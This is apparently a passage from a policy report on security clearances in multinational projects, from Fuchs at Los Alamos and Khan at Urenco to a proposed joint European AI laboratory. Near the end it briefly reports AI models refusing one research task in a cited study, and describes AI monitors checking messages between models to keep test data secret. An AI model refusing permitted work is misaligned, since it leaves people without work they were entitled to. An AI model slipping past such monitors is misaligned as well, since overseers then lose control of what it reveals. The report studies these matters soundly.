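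Both countries were also in a hurry. They were looking for German and Japanese agents as well as Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union was an ally. The Joint Committee's staff thought these pressures were probably the main reason the spies got in. The staff also reported that almost all American scientists believed building the bomb would have taken significantly longer without their British and Canadian colleagues, so repeating every investigation would have had drawbacks too.

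American officials continued to rely on British clearances after the war. In November 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission cleared Fuchs for a visit at Britain's request, without having the FBI investigate him. In early 1950 its policy was still to accept the clearances Britain and Canada gave their own staff, just as those countries accepted American ones.

The State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* show that the two governments extended this trust at meetings in Washington in January 1950. They agreed that each could decide for itself whether to employ third-country nationals on classified military work. They also had a joint board to decide whether other countries could see information they had developed together. Its decisions had to be unanimous, but for some less secret projects the two sides could agree in advance on a group of countries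 to which either could release the results. British officials asked for a note in the record that the board should work quickly and consider more than security.

The last of those meetings took place on 27 January. British police arrested Fuchs about a week later.

In March 1950 the FBI proposed that a foreign government clearing someone for American atomic work send a documented report, and that the person fill in a questionnaire the bureau could see. Under a security assurance today, the host still receives the result of the vetting but not the file.

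### Why cooperation stopped, and why it resumed

Most Anglo-American atomic cooperation had stopped years before Fuchs was arrested. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how they disagreed about what this meant. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, expected help with building reactors, but President Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. American officials also worried about having plutonium plants in Britain because it was so exposed to attack.

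Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which allowed the death penalty for disclosing "restricted data". News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was considering the bill, and Brown argues that the news strengthened opponents of any international exchange. The drafters changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

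In January 1948, the United States, Britain and Canada reached a limited arrangement known as the modus vivendi. Under it, they exchanged information in nine agreed areas, and the United States got most of the available uranium. Britain wanted a much fuller partnership, and talks on one were under way when Fuchs was arrested.

Historians disagree about how much Fuchs's arrest changed. Kassimeris and Price call it hugely detrimental to relations. *What's the Context?* (2020), the British government's history blog, says that the three countries suspended their talks but that the fundamentals of atomic cooperation did not change. Brown writes that Fuchs's confession ended the modus vivendi, but Arneson's memorandum, apparently written for the Bermuda conference of 1953, describes it as still in force, with exchanges continuing in all nine areas. Arneson blamed the Act of 1946 for the limits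 on those exchanges.

Arneson was the State Department's adviser on the subject, so his account of which arrangement was in force is probably right. The Fuchs case seems to have ended the chance of a joint weapons programme, which Brown thinks was already small, without affecting the narrower exchange. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, recalled that the talks went into "a deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office.

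Britain tried to repair the damage by vetting people more thoroughly. Under "positive vetting", officials investigated people in atomic work instead of only checking existing files for anything against them. Kassimeris and Price write that the government wanted to prove its commitment to the Americans. Some scientists lost access to classified work, and MI5 kept several of Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for years.

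Full cooperation between the United States and Britain did not return quickly. In 1951 Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected to the Soviet Union. According to State Department records, the Pentagon was then considering an exchange of finished American weapons for British plutonium that would give Britain as little information as possible.

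The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed the political situation by making the United States feel vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, used the opportunity to ask President Eisenhower to pool their countries' efforts. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in Washington on 3 July 1958, and it took effect 32 days later.

The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations, 1959) allows each government to share information only if it decides that doing so will not create an unreasonable risk. Neither government may let its security standards for the other's information fall below those in force when the agreement began. The recipient needs the supplier's permission to pass anything to a third country, unless the supplier has told the recipient that the third country already has the same information.

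One clause lets the supplier specify "the categories of persons who may have access" to what it sends, a power that the Quebec Agreement did not mention. In 1943 the Americans accepted the people Britain vouched for. Since 1958 they have been able, for example, to restrict a reactor design to people who hold only British citizenship, without having to question Britain's vetting of anyone else.

The agreement also covered the sale of one complete submarine reactor to Britain, with the information needed to build and operate such a plant. Rolls-Royce's long experience of exchanging reactor secrets with American firms dates from this agreement. The company's president described that experience to MPs in the AUKUS inquiry.

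### Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared a secret technology through a company, Urenco. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and it took effect in July 1971. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to increase the proportion of the isotope that reactors use. The same machines can make material for a bomb, so the governments needed to control the designs even though Urenco's business was civil.

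Each country vets its own people, but the treaty commits all three to common security procedures and a common approach to classification. A Joint Committee of the three governments decides unanimously on questions about security procedures, classification, and transfers of the technology to other countries. Urenco's managers can sell enriched uranium to a foreign power company, but they need the approval of all three governments to give it a centrifuge drawing.

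The best-known failure happened at a subcontractor. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch authorities had approved him on the understanding that he would see only low-level information. But he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 spent about two weeks there translating secret German reports on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led its enrichment programme, which used centrifuges based on the Dutch and German designs.

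West Germany therefore lost its secrets through Khan, a Dutch firm's employee whom it had never vetted. More careful vetting might have kept him out, but even the approval he had did not entitle him to see those reports. His employers and the plant failed to enforce need-to-know. Common rules and a committee of governments gave West Germany a say in principle over who received its technology, but it had no practical control over who worked in Almelo.

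Later treaties let the technology into two more countries without revealing all of its secrets to either. In 1992 the three governments signed an agreement with the United States in Washington to allow a Urenco plant in that country. The plant opened in New Mexico in 2010, after plans for an earlier site failed. The Treaty of Cardiff, which the three governments signed with France in July 2005, allowed the French nuclear company Areva to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company, Urenco's centrifuge manufacturer. The treaty took effect about a year later.

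Both plants use centrifuges on what the industry calls a "black box" basis, meaning the operators can run the machines but don't learn how to make them. American technicians need clearances for some of this work, but far fewer people need to know the most sensitive details than if the United States were building its own copies. The Pentagon's 1951 idea of exchanging weapons for plutonium was attractive for a similar reason.

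This works when a partner wants a product, but it would not have worked at Los Alamos, where the scientists Britain contributed had to understand the bomb to help design it.

### Galileo after Brexit

Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) is an encrypted signal for governments. Their armed forces and emergency services can use it when an enemy is jamming ordinary navigation signals. Under a 2011 EU decision, every member state may use the service. A country outside the EU needs an agreement on protecting classified information and another on access to the service. Britain helped approve these rules when it was a member.

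British companies had important roles in Galileo. Surrey Satellite Technology built the navigation payloads for the first generation of operational satellites, and Airbus ran work on the ground control system from Portsmouth. Britain's position changed after it voted to leave the EU, well before its membership ended in January 2020. In January 2018 the EU chose Spain to replace Britain as host of the back-up security monitoring centre. That spring, Airbus told MPs that it would have to move the Portsmouth work to France and Germany if it won the next contract.

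The EU was prepared to discuss letting Britain use the encrypted signal, but it would not let British firms keep designing and building the secure parts of the system, nor would it give the British government the technical information it wanted. Theresa May, then prime minister, announced in November 2018 that Britain would not rely on Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure. Her government spent money on plans for a British alternative, which ministers abandoned in 2020.

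None of this depended on a finding that British vetting had become worse. Suppose an engineer in Portsmouth had spent five years working on the same encryption unit with the same clearance. Her record was as good after Britain left as before, but her employer could no longer compete for the secure work, and Britain had become a third country under the release rules.

Britain and the EU concluded an agreement on exchanging classified information alongside their trade deal in December 2020. The agreement met one of the two conditions for access to the encrypted service but did not restore the contracts.

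### GCAP and Japan's new clearance law

Britain, Italy and Japan announced the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and want its fighter to enter service in 2035. In December 2023 they signed a convention to create an intergovernmental organisation that manages the programme. The convention took effect in December 2024. The organisation is based in Reading, England, and its first chief executive was a Japanese official, Masami Oka. The three lead companies own equal shares in a joint venture, Edgewing, which designs the aircraft.

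Japan already had agreements on protecting classified information with Britain, from 2013, and Italy, from 2016, and Britain and Italy both belong to NATO, so the three partners started with a legal basis for exchanging secrets. Each country still vets its own staff. In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained publicly about the release of technology rather than about clearances, saying that Britain was not sharing enough with its partners.

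Japan has also extended its clearance system. Under a 2013 law, officials vet people for access to "specially designated secrets" in defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Nearly everyone cleared under the law works for the government. Japanese firms complained that this put them at a disadvantage in foreign projects where partners expected company staff to have clearances.

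Parliament passed a second law in May 2024, and it took effect on 16 May 2025. It covers "critical economic security information", such as government information about weaknesses in essential infrastructure or supply chains, at a level roughly equivalent to CONFIDENTIAL. A company must show that it can protect the information, and its employees must agree to vetting. Investigators ask about links to espionage and terrorism, criminal records, past mishandling of information, drugs, mental health, alcohol and finances. A favourable finding normally lasts ten years. Someone who leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years.

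The new law probably matters less to GCAP than its timing suggests. The fighter's most sensitive secrets are defence information, which the 2013 law and Japan's separate defence secrecy rules already covered. The new law could help more with civil technologies that have military uses, or with suppliers that have never done defence work. It also does not require Britain or Italy to accept Japanese clearances.

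### How the four compare

| Project | Who vetted staff | Who controlled release | Time to set up | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Britain vetted its mission, and the United States accepted the result | The two governments, with a joint committee | A year of stalled talks, then 4 months from signature to first arrivals | Spies entered on British assurances |
| Urenco | Each country, under common procedures | A committee of governments, unanimously | About 16 months from signature to entry into force | A Dutch subcontractor's employee took Dutch and German designs |
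| Galileo's encrypted service | Each member state | The EU, under rules its members had approved | Not comparable, because the rules grew out of EU membership | British firms lost secure work when Britain left |
| GCAP | Each country | The partner governments | Just under 12 months from signature to entry into force | Italy complained that Britain shared too little |

In each project, staff normally relied on their own country's vetting. Politics explains the differences in speed more than the security rules do. Roosevelt and Churchill could act within months because they were at war and answered only to a small circle. The GCAP partners had to get their convention through three parliaments, but they could use existing security agreements. The Almelo governments were setting up a company as well as a security system, so it is unclear from the sixteen months how long either would have taken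 alone.

The long break in cooperation after 1946 had several causes that are hard to separate. The United States wanted to keep its monopoly, both countries needed uranium, and Britain wanted its own bomb. Spy cases also gave opponents of sharing a powerful argument. But poor British vetting was probably not the main obstacle, because the stricter system introduced after the Fuchs case did not soon restore cooperation. Cooperation recovered only after Sputnik made the United States want British help again.

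Commercial interests may also have affected Galileo. French, German and other European firms stood to gain the secure contracts that British firms lost, and the dispute was part of a wider and often bitter negotiation over Britain's departure. The EU had a real security reason to limit a non-member's access to the design of its encryption, but its public statements cannot show how much that reason mattered compared with the others.

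The four cases also include only projects that governments managed to start. If officials abandoned an idea because they could not agree on whose clearances to trust, it would probably have left no treaty to examine, so these cases may make security rules look like less of an obstacle than they are. They give better evidence about what happens after people gain access. In the two worst leaks, Fuchs and Khan each had some form of approval from one partner and then saw far more of another partner's secrets than his own work required.

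## What would a joint AI laboratory with multinational staff inherit?

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched a joint AI laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a public-private effort to advance "sovereign" AI research. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years on top of public computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and gives an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

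An AI-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), describes EFAI as an open research laboratory. If it publishes most of its work, few of its staff may need a clearance. A laboratory that trained models on military data, or tested them against government secrets, would need to clear many more.

### What the existing proposals say about vetting

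Several researchers have proposed larger joint projects. They have thought hard about votes, money and computing power, but mostly not about clearances.

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield is the exception. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an American-led project modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies get access according to what they contribute. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would vet the staff. Belfield says AI researchers could face citizenship rules, questions about their finances and drug use, a requirement to get permission to attend foreign conferences, and work in cramped, windowless rooms. He expects such measures to seriously harm recruitment and slow the research.

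Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. The project would therefore encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The proposal calls for very strong security, which it says staff would find arduous, but its main text does not specify who would vet them.

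*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized countries should build advanced AI without the United States or China. It says that membership should take account of national security risks, but it does not discuss vetting or clearances either. Uppsala University (2026) restated the paper's case in August.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes a mainly European laboratory with two tiers of membership. Full members could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. The laboratory would need widespread staff clearances only if the models became extremely dangerous.

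| Proposal | Members | Who decides on releasing weights | Who vets staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Mainly the United States | The United States |
| Forethought | Nine founders, with others free to join | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Does not say |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized countries with strong AI sectors | Left to the founders | Does not say |
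| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The member countries | Does not say |

If the founders also left vetting out of their treaty, the ordinary national rules would apply. Suppose, for example, that Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and Switzerland set up a laboratory near London. Each owns a tenth of it and sends researchers.

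### Which work would governments classify?

If no government classified their work, the laboratory's staff could train a model on public web pages and protect the weights without security clearances. They could use contracts and trade-secret law, as a company would. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading AI companies already rely mainly on trade secrets.

The ten governments would probably classify some things from the first day:

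- data from their armed forces and intelligence agencies
- tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a particular network
- intelligence about who is trying to steal the weights
- known weaknesses in the laboratory's own defences.

It is harder to say when governments would classify the weights of a general model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for limits on publishing weights as models become more dangerous. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order that gives the government an exclusive early look at "covered models", which are defined by a classified threshold. Under a similar rule, most of the laboratory's researchers could not find out whether the model they were training had crossed the threshold.

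The laboratory's legal form also affects who can classify its work. An international organisation created by treaty could do so itself, but under British rules a company would have to leave classification to governments.

### Who would control weights trained on several countries' secrets?

Suppose Britain, France and Japan each lend the laboratory SECRET sonar recordings, and researchers use them to train a model that recognises submarines. The researchers could put the French material in a separate annex of a report, but they cannot separate it within the model, because training spreads the influence of each recording across millions or billions of numbers.

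If officials treated the submarine model the way Canada and Japan treat documents based on a classified drawing, Britain, France and Japan could each veto its release. Governments wrote these agreements for documents and equipment, so officials would have to decide whether a model's weights count as either.

Releasing data that came from all ten members to an outsider would require consent from all ten. If each government had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all ten would agree only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If seven consents were enough, the chance would be about 99 percent. Governments often follow their allies, so unanimity is probably more likely than this calculation suggests, but giving ten governments a veto would still make release slow and uncertain.

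Forethought's two-thirds rule would help, though the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could still block a release. The proposal also makes the joint organisation the owner of its models, which settles who may sell or copy them but does not cancel France's rights over French secrets used in training. The founding treaty would have to state that a member that lends data gives up its veto over the resulting weights, and some members would then lend less data.

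If France left and withdrew permission to use its data, the laboratory might have to retrain its model without them. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that the figures are rough. Retraining would cost on that scale for a general model with French secrets in its main training data, and far less for a submarine detector.

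The simplest precaution is to keep secrets out of the shared model. The laboratory could train it on unclassified data and give each member a copy to train further at home on its own classified data. Each adapted copy would then have only one originator. Belfield suggests a similar arrangement, in which licensed bodies in each country receive the weights and adapt them under supervision. The disadvantage is that Britain's copy would recognise only the submarines that Britain had recorded.

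Members could also train a shared model while each keeps its data at home, a method called federated learning. The French recordings would stay in France but still influence the shared weights, which would raise the question of consent again. Federated learning can also be slow. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

### Who would vet the staff, and who would trust the laboratory?

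By default, each country would vet its own nationals and confirm their clearances to Britain. Seven of the countries belong to NATO, but NATO's agreement would not cover a project outside the alliance. The ten countries would need their own treaty or up to 45 bilateral agreements. Some of these bilateral agreements already exist, though Canada's with France is apparently not yet in force.

Researchers from other countries might have nobody to vet them. For most international contracts, Britain vets only British nationals, so an Indian researcher who had lived in London for two years would have to rely on a clearance from India. The other nine members would then have to decide whether to accept it.

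The laboratory's ownership is another difficulty, because from any member's perspective, foreign governments own nine-tenths of it. Under the American test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), this would be a serious concern, and NATO members must consider ownership too. Every member's security authority could therefore conclude that the laboratory is under foreign control.

The usual remedies would not work here, because they keep foreign owners away from classified information. If all ten members insisted on them, each government would have an owner's full rights only under its own rules, and the other nine members' rules would exclude it as foreign.

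The problem would remain even if the shares were unequal. Under Forethought's plan, the laboratory would be mostly American-owned, which might satisfy the United States, but for Germany and Japan it would be a foreign-controlled company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes that one or more companies with shareholders from many countries develop AGI, which could raise the same question of foreign control wherever a company sought a clearance.

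The members could agree by treaty that ownership by another member does not count as foreign, and let a joint committee supervise security, as Urenco's three governments do. Some members might first have to change their laws.

### Approving the data centre

Even cleared researchers could not train a model on SECRET recordings until officials had approved the computers. American companies told MITRE that approval took nearly seven months on average, but this was for intelligence systems that were probably much simpler than a modern AI data centre. Abecassis and colleagues expect each of Europe's planned "gigafactories" to contain more than 100,000 specialised chips, and note that American companies sell much of this hardware.

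AI researchers usually discuss the security of such sites in terms of five levels proposed by the research organisation RAND, which describe how hard it is to steal an AI model's weights. The top two are for defence against hostile states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A laboratory still needs a government's permission to hold classified information, so it could reach the fourth level and be unable to load a SECRET file.

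Governments may need to work out what approval should involve. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends trials of secure AI development sites with audited controls on access to model weights. It also draws on RAND's work in favouring partnerships in which the government provides secure buildings and counterintelligence while companies do the research.

Using several sites could also complicate security approval. Forethought would spread the data centres across the founding countries, with half the capacity in the United States, and give every founder's leaders a switch that could shut them down. This makes political sense because it stops the host from seizing the project. But if the members followed NATO's practice, authorities in every country with part of the network would have to approve the system. They might also object to nine foreign connections that could each turn off a classified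 system. Belfield prefers one site, partly because he thinks a scattered network would be harder to protect.

### How many leading researchers would a members-only rule exclude?

Governments could avoid some of the vetting problems by employing only citizens of member countries. For an AI laboratory this would be costly.

In 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study reported in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that people of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 percent of top researchers at American institutions. That implies about 37 percent were American and 25 percent came from elsewhere.

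The table applies these figures to 100 top researchers at American institutions. The ranges are wide because only some of the 25 from other countries would be citizens of member states.

| Laboratory | Could join | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's nine founders | 37 to 62 | 38 to 63 |
| The ten-country laboratory without the United States | 0 to 25 | 75 to 100 |

These figures estimate researchers' origin, not their citizenship. MacroPolo used the country of a researcher's first degree, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "a rough proxy". Someone who studied in Beijing may have become American since. If a third of the Chinese-educated researchers had, the minimum excluded from the American-led laboratory would fall from 38 to about 25. But some of them might still fail vetting because, as Belfield notes, many government sites reject people with close relatives in hostile states.

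Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about a project without the United States or China. They write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries. This count includes a Canadian at Google in California, a Chinese citizen at a university in Toronto, and people from countries that might never join the project. A members-only rule would therefore exclude at least 13 of the 100, but one can't tell from the figure how many of the other 87 hold a member's passport.

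*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article about the same proposal, makes the stronger claim that countries outside the United States and China have "a majority of the world's top researchers". The count does not support that, because many of the 87 may now work for American companies. The list also favours established scientists, since it ranks people who label themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar by their total citations.

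More recent work comes mostly from the United States and China. In an analysis of a major AI conference in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), American institutions had about 32 percent of the papers, and mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half. If no paper was counted twice, the rest of the world had less than a fifth.

The ten-country laboratory could therefore recruit some famous scientists from its member countries, but it would struggle to fill several hundred research posts with their citizens alone. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly argue that nationality requirements for staff, which the EU's supercomputing partnership adopted, would be too damaging for the European AI laboratory they propose.

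### What happens in AI during an eight-month wait?

If EFAI had needed American-style Top Secret clearances and its first recruits had applied on launch day, an average wait of 243 days would have ended on 2 August 2027, after the laboratory is supposed to open. AI could also change a great deal in that time.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments. They gave 20 models eight research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and resisting malicious prompts. Each model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments. They then compared the computing time each model needed with what the best human expert needed on the same task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

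Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would double 2.7 times in 243 days, a sixfold gain. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. The table shows what each trend would imply for some of the waits a joint project might face.

| Wait | Days | Gain in efficiency | Gain in final results |
|---|---|---|---|
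| Notice for a visit to Britain | 28 | 1.2 times | 1.04 times |
| Average Secret clearance for an American contractor's employee | 197 | 4.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Average Top Secret clearance | 243 | 6.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Average American review of foreign ownership | 280 | 8.4 times | 1.5 times |

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95 percent range of 1.7 to 5 months for the doubling time, which implies a gain of 3 to 26 times over 243 days. The fast trend is only about a year old, and they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. A sixfold gain means that a model needs a sixth of the computing time to reach the same result, not that AI research as a whole moves six times faster.

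Even so, the trend would affect a laboratory's plans. A researcher hired mainly for her skill at choosing experiments might find, when she starts classified work, that a model chooses them better. Her post, and the classified information she needs for it, might have to change before she has used her clearance.

Some secrets might also lose their value before new staff are cleared to read them. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that freely available models trail the best closed ones by about three months in some abilities and by more than six months overall. A training method that the laboratory classified in January could be common knowledge by the time a new recruit was allowed to read about it in September. Other secrets, such as the sound of a submarine or a recipe for a pathogen, remain dangerous to reveal for years.

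### Could AI do the secret work instead?

If AI does more of the research, the laboratory may need fewer cleared people. For example, if AI cut hiring from 120 people a year, as in the earlier contractor example, to 60, the queue for Top Secret clearances would fall from about 80 people to about 40.

But an AI system would enter the secret site as software that officials had to approve, rather than as a cleared member of staff. If approval took seven months, like the approvals companies described to MITRE, the newest models outside would by then be nearly five times as efficient as the one just approved, on the same trend. Officials could instead approve a procedure for updating models, which would let the laboratory install new versions without repeating the full approval process.

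They would also have to apply need-to-know to a model. A human analyst with access to ten countries' files can read only a few of them each day, but a model could search them all and combine what it found for anyone who asked. *TasteVal* gives a small example of how to limit this. One model planned the experiments without seeing the final test data, another ran them with access to it, and two other AI systems checked the messages between them. A secret site could similarly have a model inside handle the data and send filtered results to planners outside. Security officials would want stronger guarantees, because *TasteVal* relied partly on an instruction to the model running the experiments not to reveal the test data.

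Dependence on foreign models is another concern. If the ten-country laboratory did its secret research with an American model, it would need continued permission from the company and probably from the American government. RUSI describes a recent export-control directive as direct evidence of the government's power over AI companies. A model can also refuse the work, as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did with one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks.

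AI could therefore shorten the queue for clearances, but each remaining employee would probably supervise more systems and see more classified information, so a mistake in vetting one of them would do more damage.

### An unclassified core with a small secret part

The laboratory could keep most of its work unclassified and put the weapons tests and military data in a separate, guarded unit. If a tenth of its 120 annual recruits worked there, 12 a year would need clearances, and about 8 would be waiting for one at any time. The other 108 could be Indian, Chinese or Brazilian, and could publish their work. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* also favours different levels of security and access within one institution.

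The main risk is theft from the unclassified part. The weights of the general model might be the most valuable thing the laboratory owns, and hundreds of people without clearances would work on them. Managers could reduce the risk by restricting who can copy the weights, recording every access and running ordinary employment checks, but these measures would not amount to government vetting.

### Vetting by the host country

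If the host country vets all staff, as Belfield proposes, everyone faces the same standard and joins the same queue. The authority that clears people is also close enough to inspect the site and remove someone the same day. This could suit a project in which one country provides most of the money, computers and secrets.

The other members would have to accept the host's rules. If the United States were the host, a Japanese researcher on a Limited Access Authorization normally could not use French sonar recordings, even if France and Japan partly owned the laboratory.

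The host would also collect private information about its partners' best scientists, including their debts and family troubles. Some governments would not want even a friendly country's agencies to have those files. The host could favour its own researchers by processing everyone else's clearances slowly.

### Recognition for this project only

Each member could vet its own citizens, as the AUKUS partners do under programme-only recognition, and the others could accept the result for listed posts after searching their own records for 20 working days. These searches would add four weeks if the nine other governments ran them at the same time, or 36 weeks if they ran them one after another.

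For an AI laboratory, though, recognition may save little time. Most AI researchers come from companies and universities and have probably never been vetted, whereas submarine engineers often have clearances already. The researchers would need a first investigation at home and then the four-week search. If the home investigations took as long as the American average, about 89 of the 120 annual recruits would be waiting at any time, slightly more than if the host vetted them all. If half the recruits already had clearances, the number would fall to 49.

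Recognition would also not help citizens of non-member countries unless a member agreed to vet them. Spies could seek clearance through whichever of the ten vetting systems they thought easiest to pass.

### A common vetting body

The ten governments could set up one body to investigate every applicant by the same standard. It could consider applicants from non-member countries, which would give the Indian researcher in London somewhere to apply. It could also develop expertise in the risks of this kind of work, such as a researcher's undisclosed payments from a rival laboratory.

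NATO has never set up a common body to grant clearances. Such a body would need access to police records and intelligence files, which governments are reluctant to give even to close allies. If governments kept the right to reject its decisions, an applicant could face ten vetoes. The body would also take a long time to create, since even the simpler agreement between Britain and Belgium came into force 881 days after it was signed. Its archive would list the weaknesses of everyone in the project, making it an attractive target for spies.

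A more modest version would leave the decisions to national authorities. The common body would collect their answers, including any doubts, into one file on each person. The other members could read the file to see how close a decision had been.

### Which combination would work best?

The table compares the four designs at 120 recruits a year. It assumes that every country takes as long to clear a recruit as the United States takes, on average, to grant a Top Secret clearance.

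| Design | People waiting at any time | Researchers from non-member countries | Greatest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified core, with a tenth of recruits in the secret part | 8 | Welcome in the core | Theft of unclassified weights |
| Host vets everyone | 80 | Depends on the host's rules | Partners lose control over who can work there |
| Recognition for this project | 89, or 49 if half are already cleared | Excluded unless a member vets them | Spies use the weakest system |
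| Common vetting body | Unknown | Eligible if members agree | Long delay before it can start |

The size of the secret part affects the queue far more than who does the vetting. An unclassified core with recognition of clearances for the secret unit looks the most practical combination. About nine people would be waiting at any time, the laboratory could hire most of its researchers from anywhere, and no member would have to hand its scientists' files to the host. The founders could add a common file later if they found they did not trust one another's decisions.

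None of the four designs determines who may release the weights or stops members from treating the laboratory as foreign-controlled. The founding treaty would have to deal with both.

The laboratory should also plan for a sudden need for more cleared staff. Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to decide beforehand which advances in AI would trigger wider clearances, and they expect to make such changes under great pressure. Staff who applied only after such an advance would typically wait about eight months for their clearances. The laboratory could avoid this delay by having a reserve of researchers vetted early, but Britain refuses to vet people for work they might need to do later. The members would have to agree that preparing for such an emergency is a reason to vet someone.
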